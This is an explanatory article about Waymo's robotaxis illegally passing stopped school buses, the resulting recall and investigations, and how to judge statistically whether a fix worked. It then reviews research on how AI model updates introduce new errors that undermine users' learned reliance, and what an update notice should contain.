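When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers have to wait until the arm folds back. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and began an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged that there had probably been other such incidents, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

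Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature made its cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before the release.

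Waymo's engineers noticed the rise in incidents involving stopped school buses and traced the cause in October. The company installed a software fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

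Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That figure was relevant to the service's general safety, but a parent in Austin needed to know how the cars behaved around school buses. The absence of collisions was also weak evidence, because by the rule for zero failures, two dozen collision-free passes rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per pass. Waymo argues that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing, so the real risk is probably far lower, but two dozen passes are too few to show that.

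### Incidents after the update

The Austin school district soon concluded that the fix had failed. In a memo of 20 November, its lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since a letter from Waymo on 5 November, and demanded that the cars stay off the roads while school buses were running. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo declined. But Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and took another 12 days to update every car, so some or all of the violations may have involved the old software. The district had good reason to want the cars off the road, but the violations could not show whether the fix worked without a record of each car's software version.

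Later incidents are harder to dismiss. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came towards a bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

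This was the same violation with a different immediate cause. The November update stopped cars from treating clearing the road for the bus as more important than waiting for it. Even if that change worked perfectly, it might not have prevented a car from passing a bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo says it validated the update before installing it, but replaying recorded encounters through the new software would not have revealed this problem unless the test included the remote staff. A fix might give remote staff a better view of the scene, or make the car wait whenever it detects flashing lights, regardless of their answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

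Published counts are difficult to combine because they cover different things.

| Date of count | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations linked to the recalled fault | Waymo |
| Early December 2025 | 20 incidents in the school year | Austin school district |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 violations in the school year | Austin school district |
| November 2026 | 8 citations from Austin; total confidential | NHTSA |

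The December figure comes from CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* and the January one from School Transportation News. Talk 1370 reported that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School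 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of 2026, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

### How many clean weeks show that a fix worked

If a fault occurs at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times a week, and one event doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of seeing none in $t$ weeks is

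$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose the fault occurred twice a week on average before the fix and has not occurred in the three weeks since. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of three weeks without the fault would be $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, so the rate has almost certainly fallen. If the fault had occurred only once a month, three clean weeks would follow a useless fix about half the time. For a fault that occurred $\lambda$ times a week before the fix, this chance drops to 5% after about $3/\lambda$ clean weeks, which is a week and a half at the twice-weekly rate and three months at the monthly rate.

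A fall in the rate doesn't mean that the fault has gone. Three clean weeks are still compatible with about one event a week.

Before the fix, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. The period from the end of March to early November 2026 included about 20 weeks of school, allowing for the summer holidays. At the old rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 citations. Even at one a month, it would have received between four and five, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1%. So if Waymo's statement is complete, its cars almost certainly get fewer citations than they did in autumn 2025.

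That is good evidence about the software and staff procedures in use since March, but much weaker evidence about the November fix, because there were violations in the months after it and Waymo may have made further changes since. NHTSA could therefore find the November fix inadequate even if Waymo is right that its cars now behave well.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix also doesn't establish whether the rate rose or fell. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and there were about 15 weeks of school between then and the end of March. If the rate had stayed the same, a little over 60% of the incidents in those two periods would have come after the fix. If there were 50 incidents in total, for example, 26 after the fix would mean the weekly rate fell by about a third, while 40 would mean it more than doubled. Both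 are majorities, and the published documents don't show which is closer to the truth, though they do show that the fix did not end the illegal passes.

### Counting encounters with school buses

The calculation with clean weeks assumes that incidents occur at a constant rate, but the rate varies. School buses don't run during the Christmas holidays, so three clean weeks from 20 December would show very little. The rate also changes when Waymo adds cars or moves into areas with more schools. Incidents can also cluster, for example if several happen at one awkward bus stop, which makes long gaps more likely by chance than the formula implies.

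Dividing by miles corrects for the size of the fleet but not for where and when it drives. In this invented example, Waymo expands its service by half but sends fewer cars past schools when school buses are running.

| | Seven weeks before the fix | Seven weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 14 million | 21 million |
| Encounters with stopped buses | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Illegal passes | 12 | 6 |
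| Passes per million miles | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Passes per 1,000 encounters | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The rate at which Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses has fallen by two-thirds per mile. Children are safer because fewer cars go near them, but the software fix has had no effect, since a car that meets a stopped bus is exactly as likely to pass it as before.

With encounters as the measure of exposure, a before-and-after comparison is simple. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of encounters before and after the fix. If it changed nothing, each illegal pass falls in the later period with probability

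$$\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Suppose Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses 12 times in 6,000 encounters before the fix and 5 times in 5,000 after it, half the earlier rate. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 17 passes would have a 45% chance of falling in the later period, and the chance of five or fewer falling there would be about 14%. With so few events, the halving would be weak evidence that the fix worked. A record with no passes would be easier to interpret, since 1,500 encounters without a pass would be enough to rule out the old rate of 2 per 1,000 at 95% confidence.

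In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. For every incident, it also asked for the software version and when the car requested remote help. An investigator could use those records to separate cars with the old software from updated ones, and passes made after a remote employee's answer from passes made without one. Waymo's replies are not in the published documents.

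School districts can't easily supply the missing number. Cameras on Austin's buses count the vehicles that fail to stop, but not those that wait properly. Citations are an even less complete record. Waymo found the first event it traced to the fault through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation.

Waymo claims that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Checking that claim requires knowing how often each illegally passes the stopped buses it meets. Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of illegal passes recorded in Austin that school year, according to School Bus Fleet, but there are also far more human drivers. If they illegally passed one in every 400 stopped buses they met, for example, Waymo's 24 violations would be a lower rate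 only if its cars had met more than 9,600. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own.

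## How users' reliance changes when a system is updated

When people check a system's output, the effect of an update depends on what they learned about the old version as well as on how accurate the new one is. A doctor may know from a year's use that a program that predicts hospital readmissions is reliable for elderly patients. If a new version is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, the doctor will go on trusting its predictions for them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem and proposed a way to measure it.

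### An experiment with a changing assistant

The researchers tested the effect of updates with a web game, which they also describe in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid online workers sorted 150 boxes into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each box, they could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. The game set the true answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves. They could only learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, for example those that were both blue and square.

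Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and a worker who accepted everything would have earned nothing on average. After 75 boxes, some workers received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on boxes it had got right before the update.

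Workers whose update only removed errors did better than workers who had no update. Those whose update introduced new errors did worse than workers who had no update, even though the update made the system more accurate. Their results recovered only as they relearned the system's weaknesses.

The loss can be large. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin errs accepts its advice on the 80 of every 100 boxes where it is right, and earns 320 cents. Suppose an update reduces Marvin's errors from 20 to 15 but moves them all into those 80 boxes. A worker who keeps the old habits then accepts every error and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

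Professionals might do better than these workers, because a nurse or lawyer can sometimes see that an answer is wrong. But they might also take longer to adjust, because a lawyer may not discover an invented citation for months, whereas the workers saw the result after every box in the game.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates manage this completely, so they measure how close an update comes:

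$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}.$$

Suppose the old version of a tool is right on 90 of 100 cases, and its users have learned to check the other 10. The new version is right on 94, but 5 of its 6 errors are on cases the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
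| Old version wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 85/90, or 94%. If users whose reliance was well calibrated keep checking the same 10 cases, they miss 5 errors instead of none, and 9 of their 10 checks are now unnecessary. Users who never checked anything benefit from the update, because the errors they accept fall from 10 to 6.

The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Developers should compare it with the new version's overall accuracy. A new version that is 94% accurate would score about 94% even if its errors were unrelated to the old version's. A score well above the new version's accuracy means that users' experience of the old version is still a useful guide.

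The score also counts new errors that do no harm because users catch them, such as errors in reconciliations that users always check. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a second, "local" kind of compatibility, which covers only the cases a particular user trusts the system to handle.

### Training a new version to avoid new errors

Standard training does nothing specifically to preserve the old version's successes. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but the new versions got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. Most real updates probably change a system less than this 25-fold increase in data did.

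Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors. Training normally minimises a loss $L$, which is larger the more wrong the model is on an example. They replace it with

$$L_c = L + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ equals $L$ on examples the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

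The penalty can reduce accuracy, because training puts less weight on correcting the old model's errors. In all three applications, Bansal and colleagues could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the loss was noticeably larger close to full compatibility. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and poorly calibrated.

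Some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting to avoid new errors. In the example with 100 cases, a version with 92 right answers and one new error would be less accurate than the version with 94, but users who kept their old habits would miss one error instead of five. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and found that the benefit varied widely between them.

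### Negative flips in language models

Researchers who study language models call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. They report negative flips either as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases that the old version got right, and the two rates are easy to confuse. In the example above, the 5 flips give a rate of 5% by the first measure (5 of 100) and 5.6% by the second (5 of 90). Only the second rate equals 100% minus the compatibility score.

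*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) used the first definition. It studied companies that take a general model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for their own task. They have to retrain the adapter when the general model changes. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose slightly from 72.7% to 72.9%. But there were negative flips on 10.3% of all questions, which means a compatibility score of about 86%.

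The method trains the new adapter further, one token at a time. Training keeps the adapter close to the new model when it predicts the right token and pulls it towards the old model when it doesn't. This reduced flips on HellaSwag to 6.1% of questions. Accuracy rose to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions, though the additional training may also have helped.

The method was less useful when the old model was poor. In the update from Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, the method barely reduced the flips and lowered accuracy by three points. Customers who can use a model only through an API can't apply the method, because it requires access to both models' inner workings.

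Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes in which both versions are wrong but give different answers. Someone who has learned to correct a tool's usual mistake may not recognise a new one.

More recent measurements show that compatibility depends heavily on the task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested five updates to small open models. The table shows the results of replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

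| Test | Change in accuracy, points | Old right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 | 5.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 | 12.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | +2.8 | 13.5% |
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Multiple choice, hard science (GPQA) | +4.5 | 41.5% |

Accuracy rose on every test, but the new models got wrong between 2.6% and 41.5% of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly. The highest figures partly reflect luck, because the models did little better than guessing on GPQA, and a new model would not be expected to guess the same answers correctly. Users would hardly have learned to trust the old model on those questions. They are more likely to be caught off guard in programming, where the new model failed an eighth of the problems the old one had solved.

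When each model is run only once, random variation can also look like a lasting change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked old and new models each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a quarter of the changes found by running each model once were not reliable when checked against the ten runs, and the single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes.

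Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen3 improved in three subjects and got worse at law. The evidence for these declines is not strong. The number of questions on which Qwen3 did worse could be due to chance, and the preprint gives conflicting totals for Llama, with 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another.

An update can also undo what people have learned about wording their requests. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave different models the same two prompts for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, agreement with human graders on one set of queries fell from 56% to 36% with the simpler prompt, but rose from 39% to 45% with the more elaborate one. A team that had tuned the simpler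 prompt for the old model would therefore have found the new one much worse.

### Whether confidence scores reveal the new errors

If a system were less confident about its new errors, users could spot them without being notified. Sheng and Lu tested this using the probability a model gives to its own answer. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had answered correctly, the new version's confidence distinguished well between new errors and answers that were still correct, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.85. Across all questions, the AUROCs for detecting new errors fell to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that neither version can answer, and users rarely know which questions the old version would have got right.

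Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. But the old model gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have handled correctly. Only one trial showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. The researchers also chose the signals after seeing the results.

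Even a good confidence score may not lead to better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game could press a button that always gave the right answer, but most people don't have that option.

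### Telling people where a system fails

A more direct approach is to describe the system's weak points. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The study involved 225 people and covered fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate, both because people noticed more of the AI's failures and because they relied on it more where it did well. A general warning can help people notice failures, but it can't show them where to rely on the system more.

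Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The experimenters suspected that information overload was the cause. A statement such as "often wrong on scanned pages" is much easier to take in than an account of how the model reaches its answers.

Another option is to intervene during the task, but there is little evidence that this works. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates how much a user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, and responds when the two differ. The chatbot was designed to give explanations to users who trusted it too much. In the six cases where it corrected its output instead, the gap narrowed every time. However, six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, and there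 was no control group. An observer's ratings also determined how much trust the chatbot deserved, so the gap may have narrowed because the observer rated the corrected chatbot more highly, not because users became more careful.

Results from volunteers may not carry over to experienced staff. Of the 61 laboratory studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, 29 reported recruiting students and only eight reported recruiting experts. Experts can recognise wrong answers more easily, but may have stronger habits to unlearn after an update.

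### What an update notice should contain

These experiments suggest that an update notice should tell users which kinds of task have improved, which have got worse, and what to check now. The invented notice below is for a company's document tool that was tested on 2,000 cases of each kind of work. As in the first section's example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2%.

| Kind of work | Errors before | Errors now | Right before, wrong now | What to do |
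|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% | Start checking every result |
| Letters to regulators | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | Keep checking, including parts that used to be reliable |
| Dates from scanned contracts | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | Stop routine checks |
| Dates from typed contracts | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | Continue without checks |

The change that could do the most harm comes first, because staff who rely on the tool for reconciliations would otherwise keep accepting its results. The error rate for letters has not changed, but 3% of all letters were right before the update and are now wrong. Someone who had found that only letters citing a statute needed checking can no longer safely skip the rest.

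Telling staff to stop checking requires stronger evidence than telling them to start. In the first section's example, an unnecessary check wastes 10, but leaving outputs with a 10% error rate unchecked loses an average of 50 per output. The company should therefore end routine checks only when the whole confidence interval for the error rate is below 2%. For the scanned contracts, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.8%, so the company can justify telling staff to stop checking. With 500 test cases and the same error rate, the interval would extend well above 2%.

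Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is enough. Developers may update a system too often for busy experts to keep relearning it, and the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand. Reporting by kind of work makes the changes easier to summarise, and the company could send a notice only when the advice in the last column changes. But a notice can cover only the kinds of work that someone has tested. Someone also has to realise that the system has changed, and developers do not always announce updates. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update that it later had to withdraw.

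If the old version is still available, the company could use it for reconciliations and the new one for everything else. Staff could then keep their habits for reconciliations, and the company wouldn't need a signal to identify individual risky requests. If the supplier plans to withdraw the old version, this solution is temporary.

None of the experiments above tested a notice like this on staff whose tool had just changed. A company could test this by sending the notice to a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing the share of new errors each half catches. If staff caught 40% of the errors without the notice and 60% with it, each half would need to encounter about 94 errors for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each half would need to encounter more if the same people encountered several errors.
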